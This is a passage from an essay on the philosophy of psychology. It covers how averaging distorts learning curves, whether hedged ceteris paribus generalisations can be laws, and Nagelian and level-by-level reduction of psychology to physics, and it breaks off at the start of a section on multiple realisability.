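In 1956 the American psychologist William Estes showed that for some kinds of curve the average has the same form as the individual curves, while for others it doesn't. If every learner's score rises in a straight line, the average is also a straight line, even if the slopes differ. But if every learner approaches a limit exponentially at a different rate, the average is not exponential. Estes still saw a use for averages. A theory about individuals implies something about the group's average, so an average can refute the theory, though it cannot show which theory is right.

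In 2004, Randy Gallistel, Stephen Fairhurst and Peter Balsam examined individual learning curves from animal experiments, including pigeons learning to peck at a lit key, rabbits learning to blink at a signal, and mice learning to find a platform in a pool of water. The group curves rose gradually, but most individual animals switched abruptly from hardly responding to responding about as much as a trained animal. They differed mainly in when they switched. Gallistel and his colleagues concluded that the gradual curve was an artefact of averaging. An animal might build up an association slowly and respond only once it is strong enough, so a sudden change in behaviour doesn't prove that the learning was sudden. Even in that case, the group curve would not show how the association grew.

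Averaging has also cast doubt on one of psychology's best-known quantitative laws, the power law of practice. Under this law, the time people take over a task falls as a power of the number of times they have done it. Each doubling of practice cuts the excess over a person's shortest possible time by the same proportion, so each extra trial removes a smaller proportion than the one before. Under the rival exponential law, every trial removes the same proportion.

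An average of exponential learning curves can look like a power law. If two people both begin 1,000 milliseconds above their best possible times, and in every session one halves her excess while the other reduces his by a tenth, their average excess falls by 30 per cent in the first session, to 700 milliseconds, and by 24 per cent in the second, to 530. By the eleventh session the fast learner has almost nothing left to gain, and the average is falling by only about 10 per cent per session. The average's percentage improvement shrinks with practice, as it does under a power law, although each person's stays constant.

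Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort tested the two laws in 2000 on 7,910 series of practice trials from 475 people. The exponential fitted better than the power function in every unaveraged data set, and averaging shifted the results towards the power function. They declared the power law "repealed". Peter Delaney and colleagues had defended a narrower form of it in 1998, arguing that people doing mental arithmetic follow a power law within each strategy they use, such as calculating an answer or remembering it, and that mixing the strategies hides this. In 2018, Heathcote, Brown, Mewhort and Nathan Evans found that in most tasks the best description was an exponential that begins after a delay, during which people improve slowly.

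The dispute matters for reduction because a reductionist has to know which law to derive. A neuroscientist who took the power law to describe individuals might look for a change in nerve cells that slows down as that law predicts. If Heathcote and his colleagues are right, she would be trying to explain something that happens in no learner's brain. She would instead need to derive an exponential law for each person, and the power law would then follow from averaging over people who learn at different rates. Similar caution applies to the smooth curves of average error that researchers plot while training neural networks.

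### Effects that nearly everyone shows

Some averages describe the direction of an effect in nearly every individual. In the Stroop task, people see the names of colours printed in coloured ink and name the ink's colour. They are slower when the word names a different colour, such as "red" in green ink, than when word and ink match. In most experiments a few participants seem to show the opposite effect, but this is weak evidence that they do. Suppose a person's true effect is 60 milliseconds, her individual response times have a standard deviation of 200 milliseconds, and she does 50 trials of each kind. Her measured effect will have a standard error of 40 milliseconds, and in about 7 per cent of such experiments she will appear faster when word and ink conflict.

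Julia Haaf and Jeffrey Rouder developed a method in 2017 that takes this noise into account. They compare a statistical model in which everyone's true effect has the same direction with one in which some people's effects may be reversed. For Stroop interference, the data favoured the model in which everyone is slower when word and ink conflict, though by different amounts. The process is therefore not ergodic, because that would require everyone to have the same average effect. But a psychologist can still say that conflicting words slow each person down. McManus and colleagues expect effects to have the same direction for everyone more often in perception, where people share much of the relevant physiology, than in social judgement, where they differ in values and knowledge.

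An average is enough for many practical decisions. Suppose a clinic randomly chooses which patients to remind of their appointments, and 70 per cent of those reminded attend, compared with 60 per cent of the others. If it then reminds the next 1,000 similar patients, it can expect about 100 more of them to attend than without reminders, and plan its staffing accordingly. Adolf and Fried make the same point about drug trials, where random assignment lets researchers estimate the effect on the average person, provided that conditions stay the same.

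The extra hundred could be 100 people who come only because of the reminder, or 120 such people minus 20 who would have come but stayed away because the reminder annoyed them. The clinic would need the same staffing either way. But a doctor deciding whether to remind a particular patient would have to find out which patients are annoyed by reminders, and she could not learn from the trial's averages alone whether there were any.

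## Can a generalisation with exceptions be a law?

When we explain why Ann crossed the road, we rely on the generalisation that people try to do what they believe is the best way to get what they want. Taken literally, this is false, because Ann sometimes doesn't try to cross even when she believes crossing is the best way to get what she wants, and a single F that isn't G makes "all Fs are G" false.

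The usual remedy for exceptions is to add "other things being equal", or *ceteris paribus*. But if this means only "unless something stops the person", and we count whatever was going on when she didn't try as stopping her, we are claiming only that people try except when they don't, which is true whatever anyone does. In 1993 the philosopher Marc Lange put this as a dilemma, that many of the claims we accept as laws are either false or empty. He compared an empty hedge to a runner's claim that she can run a four-minute mile, to which she adds a new exception after every failure.

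### Holding things constant and keeping them out

"Other things being equal, drivers with more alcohol in their blood are more likely to crash" compares drivers who differ in alcohol but are alike in whatever else matters. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, an experimenter can test a claim like this without knowing what the other things are, because random assignment makes the groups alike in them, apart from chance differences. "Other things being equal, planets move in ellipses" instead requires that nothing except the sun pulls noticeably on the planet. It isn't enough for the other pulls to stay constant. The generalisation about wanting also has to exclude interference, because a sprained ankle can stop Ann from doing what she wants even if the sprain stays the same.

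Such a clause is harmless if someone can spell it out. A heated metal bar expands in proportion to the rise in temperature, unless somebody is hammering on its ends. Earman and Roberts (1999), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, call this a lazy use of the clause, because physicists could add that no outside stress acts on the bar. Nobody could list everything that might stop Ann from acting. The list would have to include stronger wants, ringing phones and brain haemorrhages, and the philosopher Stephen Schiffer pointed out that psychologists probably have no words for many of the physical conditions that would stop her. So the clause has to exclude interference in general, and we need some way to recognise interference other than by Ann's failure to act.

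### Completing conditions

Fodor thought that more basic sciences could supply the conditions psychologists cannot state. Suppose that on this occasion Ann's wanting and believing consist in a certain brain state. In 1991 Fodor defined a "completer" as a further condition that guarantees, together with the brain state, that she tries to cross, when neither does alone. On the simplest version of his account, the hedged law is true if every brain state that could make up the want and the belief has a completer, even if nobody knows what the completers are.

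Schiffer objected that some of these brain states probably have no completer. Fodor replied that this doesn't matter if they have completers for many other laws about the same mental state. Mott objected in 1992 that thirst appears in many good laws, so by this standard "thirsty people eat salt" would be a true hedged law even if no thirsty brain state ever led anyone to eat salt. Silverberg suggested also requiring that sufficiently many of the brain states have completers for the law in question. This excludes the salt example, but Silverberg himself thought "sufficiently many" was as vague as "other things being equal".

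Completers are also too easy to find. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, considers the claim that all people with normal nervous systems speak English with a southern American accent. If the world is deterministic, a normal nervous system and the right sort of childhood together guarantee the accent, but neither does alone. The childhood is therefore a completer, though nobody would call the claim a law.

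The belief-desire generalisation has the same problem. Suppose Ann has vowed to keep away from whatever tempts her. Her want and belief, together with the vow and enough further detail, guarantee that she stays on her side of the road. The vow alone does not guarantee this. If we can find something similar for every brain state that makes up such a want and belief, then "people avoid doing what would get them what they want" is as good a hedged law as the original. Woodward also doubts that a condition nobody can describe could make an explanation enlightening.

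### A promise to explain the exceptions

In 1995 Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey compared asserting a hedged law to writing a cheque, because whoever asserts the law promises that each exception has an explanation, and that whatever explains the exception also explains something else. If Ann stays at home because of her ankle, the ankle also explains why she limps. Saying that she can't really have wanted coffee doesn't count if the only evidence is that she stayed at home. A law that meets this requirement is clearly better than the runner's boast, because the runner's exceptions explain only her failures.

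Earman and Roberts reply with a counterexample, the claim that all spherical bodies conduct electricity. A rubber ball doesn't, but its molecular structure explains why, and also explains how it behaves when heated. Every sphere that doesn't conduct has a similar explanation, so the claim passes the test. But being round has nothing to do with conducting electricity. The belief-desire generalisation also passes, but that gives us little reason to think it is a law if the claim about spheres passes too.

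Pietroski and Rey could add the requirement that being F must be relevant to being G. Earman and Roberts doubt that anyone can explain this kind of relevance without already knowing what a hedged law is. This seems too pessimistic, because a manufacturer with no theory of laws could mould the same rubber into balls and cubes and find that the shape makes no difference.

Another difficulty is that the promise assumes every exception has a cause that someone could identify. If nerve cells fire partly by chance, Ann might fail to act and nothing would explain why. Pietroski and Rey would then have to reject the law, but a little randomness in the nerves hardly seems a reason to deny that people act on their wants.

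### What normally happens

Gerhard Schurz interprets the hedged laws of biology, psychology and the social sciences as claims about what is normal. "Birds can fly" means that birds normally can, and this implies that most of them can, which we can check by counting. Without some requirement that a law hold in most cases, "the sky is cloudless unless something interferes" would count as a law even in a town where it rains every day. Schurz thinks evolution explains why these sciences have such laws. Living things have to keep themselves within certain limits to stay alive, and they wouldn't have survived if they had usually failed to do so.

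Millikan and other critics deny that what is normal must also be common. Hardly any sperm fertilise an egg, although that is what sperm are for. A defender of Schurz could answer that his argument is about whole organisms. A species can survive losing nearly all its sperm, but it would die out if nearly all its members failed to find food.

Wanting is a harder case. Ann may want coffee, a nap, a new job and a talk with her sister, and know how to go about getting each of them, but she can't pursue them all at once. If we count each want separately, most probably don't lead to any attempt at a given moment. The generalisation is true more often if we restrict it to what she wants *most*. But then the claim is empty again unless we can find out what she wants most before she acts, for example by asking her. Even if the generalisation is usually true, that isn't enough to make it a law, as the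 earlier example of slippers and sleep shows.

### Psychological forces

Cartwright and Hüttemann remove the hedge by taking the law to describe a tendency. Rupert (2008), in *Ceteris Paribus Laws, Component Forces, and the Nature of Special-Science Properties*, applies a similar idea to wanting and believing. He proposes that each want or belief produces its own psychological force every time. These laws have no exceptions, and what Ann does depends on a further law about how the forces combine.

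If Ann stays at home to save money, her wish to save is one more psychological force, and the psychological law of combination still holds. But that law may fail if she has a brain haemorrhage. Rupert thinks this happens when the psychological forces would have her do one thing and the physical forces in her body another. The physical forces then prevail, because their law of combination holds with a stronger kind of necessity. He does not explain the weaker necessity of the psychological law further, and argues that explanation has to stop somewhere.

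Earman and Roberts object that any tendency can be present but too weak to matter, so citing it doesn't explain what happened. There is a good reply in physics, because physicists know how forces combine. Psychologists have no law of combination for cases like the earlier one of moving house, where asking for help reversed the effect of offering money. Rupert could say that the money exerted the same force with or without the request, but we would need the law of combination to test this. That law also has exceptions that nobody can list in psychological terms, so the problem has moved from the law about wanting to the law of combination. Lipton, who is sympathetic to dispositions, saw a similar difficulty. To say what a disposition is, we have to say when it would show itself, which is what the hedge was supposed to tell us.

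### Do the sciences need hedged laws?

Some philosophers have defended hedged laws in psychology by arguing that even the best physics has them, which Earman and Roberts deny. Newton's law of gravitation gives the force with which the sun pulls on a planet, whatever other forces are acting. A physicist who predicts an elliptical orbit has to assume that nothing else affects the planet much, but that assumption is about the planet and isn't part of the law. She can state it completely by saying that the total force on the planet equals the sun's pull. Woodward points out that physicists expect Einstein's theory of gravitation to fail at extremely small distances but still count its equations as laws. This doesn't really contradict Earman and Roberts, who claim only that fundamental theories state laws without hedges, not that the theories we have are true.

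Earman and Roberts also describe a "near-law", which falls between a strict law and a hedged one. Entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, can fall in a closed system, although the second law of thermodynamics implies that it never does. Physicists can show from the statistics of molecules that a noticeable fall is extremely unlikely, so "almost always" has an exact meaning here. Earman and Roberts think psychologists could give "most cases" a similar meaning if they had at least a sketch of how psychology reduces to neuroscience. If so, a successful reduction would give psychology something closer to laws than it has now.

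Until then, they regard hedged laws as unfinished, a sign that the theory doesn't yet make definite claims. This description fits a new hypothesis better than it fits the belief-desire generalisation, which people have relied on for thousands of years and which nobody seems close to completing.

Earman and Roberts propose that the methods social scientists supposedly use to confirm hedged laws really test a more definite claim, that in a specified population two variables are correlated within every group of people who are alike in certain listed respects. They do not propose that a hedged law *means* that two things are correlated. Their example is Jeffery Paige's study of farming societies between 1948 and 1970, which related how politically active cultivators were to their economic relations with non-cultivators, while allowing for factors such as whether progressive urban parties were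 nearby. A claim about Ann's town might be that, among adults with the same income who live equally far from a café, those who say they want coffee more go to cafés more often.

Such claims contain no open-ended clause, and Earman and Roberts think they can help to explain particular events without being laws. They object only when someone infers from them that wanting coffee and going to cafés vary together "other things being equal", because they think this adds nothing definite. But the claim about Ann's town doesn't cover the next town, or what would happen if somebody in Ann's town started to want coffee more.

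### Woodward's alternative

Barometers fall before storms because low air pressure causes both. Within one region the correlation may be very reliable, but forcing the needle down won't bring on a storm. Woodward uses this example to argue that a generalisation explains only if it would still hold under some interventions on the variables it relates. An intervention on one variable is a change that could affect the other only through the first. Suppose a friend phones Ann and falsely tells her that the café has closed, and she stays in. She may have stayed in because of her new belief or because the call kept her talking. Hanging a "closed" sign in the café window comes closer to an intervention on her belief.

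Woodward calls a generalisation that passes this test invariant. The one about barometers and storms isn't invariant at all, but those that pass can be more or less invariant. Woodward takes an example from the economist Trygve Haavelmo. On a flat, dry road, a car's speed depends in a regular way on how far the driver presses the pedal. This relationship explains the speed, but not very deeply, because a hill, a headwind or a dirty spark plug would upset it. The principles of mechanics and thermodynamics behind the engine would still hold through all these changes, and they explain why each one alters the car's speed.

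Woodward draws no sharp line between laws and other generalisations that explain. He would keep the word "law" for generalisations that hold over a very wide range, such as Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism, but he thinks much narrower ones can explain too. In one study he discusses, Eric Veblen found that when a New Hampshire newspaper's coverage of its favoured candidate went from below to above average, the candidate's vote rose by 22 per cent. If the coverage caused the rise, it helps to explain the result, even though another newspaper might have had no such influence. The belief-desire generalisation presumably holds over a wider range than this. It would still hold if people's wants and beliefs changed in many ways, but not if they were given a large enough dose of sedative. Lange thinks Woodward sets the threshold too low to separate laws from accidents, because a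 relation can count as invariant if it holds for just two values of a variable.

In psychology we often don't know the limits of the range over which a generalisation holds. Woodward replies that we don't need to. Nineteenth-century physicists explained a great deal with Maxwell's equations before anyone knew that they fail where quantum effects matter. The physicists only needed to know that the equations held for the cases they were explaining.

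But a psychologist may not know that. Physicists had good reason to think that one copper wire would behave much like another, whereas an experiment on a hundred people may not show how Ann would respond. Woodward himself says that scientists often have to find the limits case by case, as biologists did when they discovered that one gene in house mice doesn't follow Mendel's law of inheritance. He also quotes the political scientist Morris Fiorina's rule of thumb that rational choice models work best when a lot is at stake and few people are involved. Woodward notes that the theory itself gives us no reason to expect this.

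An intervention can also change the range. In many Western countries, unemployment used to be lower when inflation was higher. The economist Robert Lucas argued that a government could not exploit this for long, because employers and workers would come to expect the higher prices and unemployment would return to its old level. Woodward's reply therefore works better for explanation than for prediction. A psychologist who has tested how Ann responds to "closed" signs can explain why she stayed in today, but may have to guess what Ann will do in a new situation.

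### What depends on the answer

Many philosophers once held that to explain an event is to derive it from a law and the circumstances. If they were right, and hedged laws aren't laws, then psychologists who have only hedged laws don't explain anything. Pietroski and Rey thought this so implausible that it counted in favour of hedged laws. But there are independent reasons to doubt that explanation works this way. Wesley Salmon's counterexample is a man who takes birth control pills and doesn't become pregnant. We can derive this from the exceptionless generalisation that no man who takes the pills becomes pregnant, but the pills don't explain it, because he wouldn't have become pregnant without them either. So a generalisation without exceptions can still fail to explain. Woodward's account correctly implies that the pills are irrelevant, because changing whether a man takes them would make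 no difference to whether he becomes pregnant.

Prediction requires less than explanation does. We can predict storms from barometers, although barometers don't cause them. If Schurz is right, we can also use a psychological law to predict what is likely to happen. To predict from a tendency, we need to know how it combines with other tendencies.

The accounts differ most over what would have happened in other circumstances, such as whether Ann would have stayed at home if the café had displayed a "closed" sign. We can't tell from correlations among her neighbours, since these may not be causal, like the correlation between barometer readings and storms. A generalisation that still holds when people's beliefs change is enough to answer the question, as long as Ann and the sign are within its range.

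There is no exceptionless law about wanting and believing, but a reductionist who accepts Woodward's account doesn't have to derive one. She has to derive how people's attempts would change if their wants and beliefs changed. She could use facts about the brain to work out when this relationship would fail, such as at what dose of a sedative.

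## How did physicalists propose to carry out the reduction?

### Translation

In the early 1930s Rudolf Carnap argued that every sentence of psychology can be translated into the language of physics. Carl Hempel gave the best-known example in 1935. He held that the meaning of a sentence lies in the conditions under which we would accept it as verified. On this view "Paul has a toothache" is short for a list of observations: Paul weeps and gestures in certain ways, he utters the words "I have a toothache" when asked what is the matter, a dentist finds a decayed tooth, and instruments show changes in his blood pressure, his reactions and his nervous system.

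A complete set of translations would have shown that psychologists talk only about bodies, but not that their laws follow from the laws of physics. For example, "All the coins in this jar are copper" is about physical things, but no law of physics implies it.

The translations failed anyway, because what a belief leads someone to do depends on what they want. Suppose we translate "Ann believes the café is open" as "if Ann is near the café, she goes in". This is right only if she wants coffee. If she owes the owner money and wants to avoid him, the same belief leads her to stay away. We could add "and she wants coffee" to the translation, but then we have to translate that too, and what a want leads someone to do depends on what they believe. Asking Ann doesn't help, because her answer reveals her belief only if she understands the question and wants to tell the truth. Roderick Chisholm and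 Peter Geach both raised this kind of objection in 1957. Carnap had long before replaced full definitions with weaker statements about what a word implies under a particular test, and Hempel had come to think his early view too restrictive.

### Identities that people discover

The British philosopher Ullin Place and his Australian colleague J. J. C. Smart dropped the claim about meaning. Place suggested in 1956 that consciousness is a process in the brain in the same way that a cloud is a mass of tiny droplets. People talked about clouds long before they knew this, and they could not have learned it from the meaning of the word. Smart argued in 1959 that sensations are brain processes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Place mostly spoke of brain processes constituting conscious ones, while Smart claimed that the two are identical.

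Smart argued mainly from Ockham's razor, the principle that we should not assume more kinds of things than we need. If pains always accompany a certain brain process, a dualist can accept the correlation too, but she has to add a second kind of event and a law connecting it to the first. The argument is good only if the correlation holds.

Place and Smart proposed their theory for sensations. They still favoured treating believing and wanting as dispositions to behave, so the original theory did not cover Ann's wish for coffee. Herbert Feigl, another former member of the Vienna Circle, was more ambitious and expected psychologists' concepts of habit strength, expectancy and drive to turn out to refer to types of neural process.

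An identity alone also doesn't provide a derivation. Knowing that lightning is an electrical discharge doesn't explain why thunder follows it unless we also know that discharges heat the air and that hot air expands.

### Nagel's model

Nagel (1961), in *The Structure of Science*, set out how identities or other links could combine with laws to reduce one science to another. Some reductions need no links because both theories use the same concepts. Newton's mechanics, for example, absorbed Galileo's work on falling bodies using the same concepts of distance, time and acceleration. Reduction is harder when the laws to be derived contain a term that the more basic theory lacks, and Nagel set two formal conditions for such cases. Connectability requires extra assumptions, now usually called bridge laws, that relate the missing term to terms of the basic theory. Derivability requires that the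 laws follow logically from the basic theory and the bridge laws.

His example was the law that relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. We can derive it in a simplified form. Suppose a molecule of mass *m* bounces around in a cubical box with sides of length *L*. If its speed towards one wall is *u*, it hits that wall every 2*L*/*u* seconds, and each bounce changes its momentum by 2*mu*. On average it pushes on the wall with a force of *mu*²/*L*. The wall has an area of *L*², so the molecule contributes a pressure of *mu*²/*V*, where *V* is the volume of the box. Now add up the contributions of *N* molecules. If they move in all directions alike, the average of *u*² is a third of the average squared speed, and the total pressure *p* satisfies

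*pV* = (2/3)*NE*,

where *E* is the mean kinetic energy of a molecule. This equation doesn't mention temperature. The bridge law does, by stating that *E* = (3/2)*kT*, where *T* is the absolute temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Substituting for *E* gives

*pV* = *NkT*,

which is the gas law. If someone warms a sealed bottle of air from 300 to 330 kelvin, the mean kinetic energy rises by a tenth, and so does the pressure.

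The derivation needs more than Newton's laws and the bridge law, because Newton's laws allow a gas whose molecules all fly back and forth between the same two walls and never touch the other four. Nagel rules this out with a statistical premise. He divides the box into small regions and the range of possible velocities into small intervals, and assumes that a molecule is equally likely to be in any combination of region and interval.

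Nagel considered three things a bridge law might be: a statement about what words mean, a convention, or a factual hypothesis. The law linking temperature to the mean kinetic energy of molecules is not about what "temperature" means, since people who know nothing of molecules can say how warm milk is. Nagel thought the choice between the other two depends on how a physicist sets out the theory. If she can connect molecules to measurements only through temperature, she cannot test the bridge law and has in effect adopted a convention. If she can also calculate the molecules' energy from the gas's viscosity or from how it conducts heat, she can test whether that energy is proportional to temperature, and the law is a factual hypothesis. Redefining "temperature" as molecular energy would not help, because she would still have to show that thermometers measure that energy.

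An equation between two quantities may be too weak to reduce one to the other. Kuipers, in *The Reduction of Phenomenological to Kinetic Thermostatics*, observes that the usual bridge law also permits a "reduction" in the opposite direction, since replacing *kT* with (2/3)*E* in *pV* = *NkT* gives back the equation about molecules. He adds that the bridge law is open to criticism if such laws need to be identities. Needham denies that the temperature of a gas reduces to mean kinetic energy at all. The two do differ, because molecules all moving at the same speed in a jet have a mean kinetic energy but have not settled into the state in which a gas has a definite temperature.

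For a psychological law, Nagel's schema would look like this:

1. Whenever someone is in brain state *N*, brain state *R* follows. (A law of neuroscience.)
2. Someone is in *N* if and only if she wants something and believes that some act will get it for her. (A bridge law.)
3. Someone is in *R* if and only if she tries to do the act. (A bridge law.)
4. So whenever someone wants something and believes that some act will get it for her, she tries to do the act.

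We know from Ann's ringing phone that the conclusion is false, so at least one premise must be false. But the schema works equally well with a statistical law. If *R* follows *N* in 80 per cent of cases, then 80 per cent of people with such a want and belief try to act on them.

The "if and only if" in the bridge laws matters. Suppose everyone in *N* has such a want and belief, but only 60 per cent of the people who have them are in *N*. From the law of neuroscience we can then infer that 48 per cent of people with the want and belief are in *N* and try. We can infer nothing about the 40 per cent who are not in *N*, so the overall share who try could be anywhere from 48 to 88 per cent. Psychology also poses a difficulty that gases don't. People can want coffee, revenge or a seat by the window, and a separate bridge law for each want would yield only a separate law for each. To derive the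 general law, a reductionist would need a rule for working out what somebody wants from the state of her brain.

Nagel required evidence for a reduction's premises as well as a valid derivation, since anyone can derive a law from premises chosen for the purpose. The kinetic theory impressed physicists because it connected many laws that had seemed unrelated, and Nagel thought it would not have impressed them if it had yielded only the gas law. By the same standard, equating wanting with *N* should help to explain how wants compete and why they fade once people satisfy them.

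Nagel thought that mental states would still be real after a successful reduction. In *The Reduction of Theories*, a set of slides on Nagel's chapter, Anderson quotes his reply to the objection that a headache is not an arrangement of particles. Nagel wrote that discovering the physical conditions for headaches would explain why they occur without showing that they are illusory.

### One level at a time

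Physicalists proposed to reduce psychology to physics in several steps. In *Unity of Science as a Working Hypothesis*, Oppenheim and Putnam (1958) divided the world into six levels: elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, multicellular living things and social groups. Things on every level above the lowest are made up of things on the level below. They proposed explaining psychological laws by the behaviour of nerve cells, the behaviour of cells by their chemistry, and the behaviour of molecules by atomic physics. Reduction in their sense is transitive, so these steps together would reduce psychology to physics, though predicting a person's behaviour from her particles would still be impractical.

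Their standard was in some ways looser than Nagel's. One theory reduces another if it explains all the observations the other explains and is at least as well systematised, so it need not contain a counterpart for each of the other's terms. They also counted statistical laws as theories. But they required each level to keep to its normal vocabulary. Otherwise someone could "explain" water's transparency by inventing a property that atoms have whenever they belong to a transparent substance. Explaining Ann's behaviour by her "coffee-wanting neurons" would be much the same.

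Oppenheim and Putnam offered this as a hypothesis that deserved tentative acceptance, and they surveyed the evidence for it at each level. The evidence was strongest at the lowest level, where quantum theory explained chemical bonds and the periodic table. Between molecules and cells, they could cite James Watson and Francis Crick's five-year-old model of DNA, which suggested how a cell copies its genes. For psychology, they cited Donald Hebb's theory of the brain and Hudson Hoagland's derivation of the "Weber-Fechner law", which they said had been reduced "insofar as it seems to apply". That is a large reservation given the near miss to Weber's law, because a derivation of the exact law for loud pure tones would have reached a false conclusion.

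They also relied on networks of idealised nerve cells. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown that such cells, each either firing or silent, could carry out logical operations. John von Neumann had designed networks that tolerated random errors by repeating each operation up to 20,000 times. These results show that something made of simple parts could remember and recognise patterns, but not that brains do it that way. Oppenheim and Putnam left that question to physiologists.

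The rest of their evidence was indirect. Cells existed before animals, and isolated amoebae of some species clump together into a slug that crawls towards light. Chemists had recombined protein and nucleic acid from a plant virus and obtained an active virus. They argued that if we can produce a whole by putting parts together, the parts and their arrangement probably determine what the whole is like. This is good evidence for physicalism but weaker evidence for reduction. Their own example of synthesis at the highest level is founding a club or a trade union, and people have founded clubs for centuries without learning from it how to derive laws about clubs from the psychology of the members.

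### Corrected laws and discarded ones

Even textbook reductions do not quite satisfy Nagel's condition of derivability. Galileo held that falling bodies accelerate at a constant rate, but Newton's theory implies that a stone's acceleration increases slightly as it nears the ground, by about 0.003 per cent over a fall of 100 metres. Galileo's law contradicts Newton's theory and so cannot be derived from it, and in 1962 Paul Feyerabend concluded that successive theories generally are not related in the way Nagel described.

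In 1967 Kenneth Schaffner proposed deriving a corrected version of the old theory. Votsis and Schurz regard this as his main innovation, and they add that the corrected version has to be strongly analogous to the original. The gas law, for example, needs correcting. For 44 grams of carbon dioxide in a one-litre bottle at 300 kelvin, it predicts a pressure of about 25 bar, but the real pressure is about 22. Physicists can derive a much more accurate law by assuming that molecules take up room and attract one another. Nagel had already allowed such corrections, so Schaffner's proposal is less of a departure than it may seem.

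Clifford Hooker, Paul Churchland and John Bickle arranged reductions along a scale according to how closely the corrected law resembles the old one. At the smooth end, the basic theory yields a nearly exact counterpart of the old theory, and we conclude that the things the old theory described are real. At the bumpy end, the resemblance is so poor that we conclude those things never existed, as chemists concluded about phlogiston.

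Churchland expected neuroscience to discard most of the belief-desire generalisation. He argued in 1981 that our everyday psychology explains almost nothing about sleep, memory or mental illness, and has barely improved since the ancient Greeks. But a theory can be right about some things without explaining others. The gas law is no worse for not explaining why metals conduct electricity. Churchland's case would be much stronger if neuroscientists found nothing in the brain that combines even roughly as wants and beliefs do. If they found such states, the concept of wants could survive with corrections, as the concept of temperature has.

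Ronald Endicott objected that this approach is either not about reduction or not new. In bumpy cases it describes the replacement of one theory by another, and in smooth cases it repeats Nagel's account. Resemblance between two theories is also not enough for reduction. Improvement with practice and the cooling of a cup of coffee can both follow an exponential law, but that does not reduce learning to cooling. The philosopher C. Ulises Moulines argued more generally that a mathematical match between two theories may be an accident unless the things they describe are also related. A bridge law would supply that relation.

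In *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?* (2010), Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann argue that Nagel was right, and that the supposed difficulties either disappear or are substantial philosophical questions rather than refutations. They combine his model with Schaffner's. A scientist first derives a special case of the basic theory by adding assumptions about the system, then uses bridge laws to put it into the old theory's vocabulary, and finally shows that the result closely resembles the old law. In *Confirmation and reduction* (2011), they argue that after a reduction the two theories confirm each other, so experiments on nerve cells could support a law about learning, and vice versa.

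Physicalists still had to find the bridge laws. Lorenzetti's *Functional Reductionism in Physics* develops a method that goes back to David Lewis and fits within Nagel's framework. To reduce temperature, for example, we first describe what it does, such as becoming equal in bodies left in contact, and then look for the molecular quantity that does it. Lewis applied the same idea to the mind. He defined wants and beliefs together, as we might define locks and keys, as whatever states jointly lead people to act as they do. This avoids the circularity that made translation fail, but it leaves open whether the same brain states play these roles in everyone.

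### A law that became a probability

The reduction of the second law of thermodynamics, that the entropy of an isolated system never falls, went differently from that of the gas law. Under this law, a gas let into one half of an empty box spreads through the whole box and never gathers in one half again.

In 1876 the Austrian physicist Josef Loschmidt pointed out that if we could reverse the velocity of every molecule in the spread-out gas, the molecules would retrace their paths and gather where they started. Newton's laws allow this motion just as they allow the original one, so they cannot imply that entropy never falls.

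Ludwig Boltzmann replied by counting arrangements. If each molecule is equally likely to be in either half of a box, the chance that 10 molecules are all in the left half is about one in a thousand. For 100 molecules, it is less than one in 10³⁰. For the roughly 2.4 × 10²² molecules in a litre of air, the chance has more than a trillion zeros after the decimal point. Mechanics therefore implies a corrected law, under which a noticeable fall in entropy is overwhelmingly improbable rather than impossible.

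Even this law depends on premises that mechanics does not supply. One is that the arrangements are equally probable. Another is that a system, and ultimately the universe, began in a state of low entropy. Without this second premise, if all we know is that a glass of water contains a half-melted ice cube, the same counting implies that the cube will probably be smaller in ten minutes, but also that it was probably smaller ten minutes ago. Dizadji-Bahmani (2012) examined two recent derivations of the second law, one from classical and one from quantum physics, and judged them only partially successful.

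### What a statistical law of behaviour would need

A reductionist can take some encouragement from this, since an exceptionless law turned into a probability and physicists still count it among their best. Psychologists' laws are often probabilities from the start. Suppose 70 per cent of the patients whom a clinic reminds of their appointments attend. To derive this figure, we need a probability for each physical state in which a reminded patient and her surroundings might be. Let *M* be the set of those states, *A* the set of states that lead to attendance, and *μ* the weight that the probabilities give to a set. If physics is deterministic, then

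P(attends, given a reminder) = *μ*(*M* and *A*) / *μ*(*M*),

and the states that lead to attendance must have 70 per cent of the weight of *M*. If some events in the brain are irreducibly random, each state in *M* has its own chance of leading to attendance, and we need the weighted average of the chances.

Boltzmann's even weighting won't work for *μ*. Most possible arrangements of the atoms in a human body do not form a human body. Even if we include only those that form a patient with an appointment, weighting them evenly gives us no reason to expect the right share of patients with cars or good memories. We would need a survey to find those shares. Some philosophers, including Loewer, think a probability distribution over the early states of the universe would also fix them, but nobody could calculate them from it. The survey's results would describe physical facts, so a physicalist could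 consistently use them. However, the derived law would hold only while the shares stayed the same and the buses kept running.

Other statistical laws depend much less on the weighting. A tossed coin lands heads about half the time for almost any spread of tossing speeds, because the result alternates between heads and tails as the speed increases slightly. A reductionist who knows this doesn't have to measure how fast people actually toss coins.

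Some laws of perception may result from averaging over many nerve cells. If a judgement of loudness depends on the average activity of 100 cells that vary independently, the average will vary only a tenth as much as a single cell, whatever the exact pattern of each cell's variation. But nerve cells are less independent than molecules in a thin gas. Ehud Zohary, Michael Shadlen and William Newsome found in 1994 that neighbouring cells in the visual cortex of monkeys tend to vary together, so averaging over more than about a hundred cells reduces the variation little further. To derive a law of perception from the activity of nerve cells, one would have to include how strongly the cells vary together, which neuroscientists can measure.

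Wanting and believing pose a second problem besides the weighting. If *M* is the set of physical states in which someone wants coffee, we cannot calculate *μ*(*M*) until we know which states belong to *M*, and we can learn that only from a bridge law.

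## Does it matter that one mental state can have different physical bases?

A bridge law for wanting coffee has to describe in physical terms what everyone who wants coffee has in common, and there may be no such thing. In 1958 Hilary Putnam proposed reducing psychology to physics one level at a time. By 1967 he thought it was hopeless to identify pain with a brain state, because that would require finding a physical state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses share whenever they are in pain, and that no creature could be in without being in pain.

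Philosophers call a mental state multiply realisable if different physical states can constitute it in different cases, and call those physical states its realisers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives as examples of realisers the brain states of mammals, the electronic states of suitably programmed computers, and states of green slime in extraterrestrials.

### Fodor's argument

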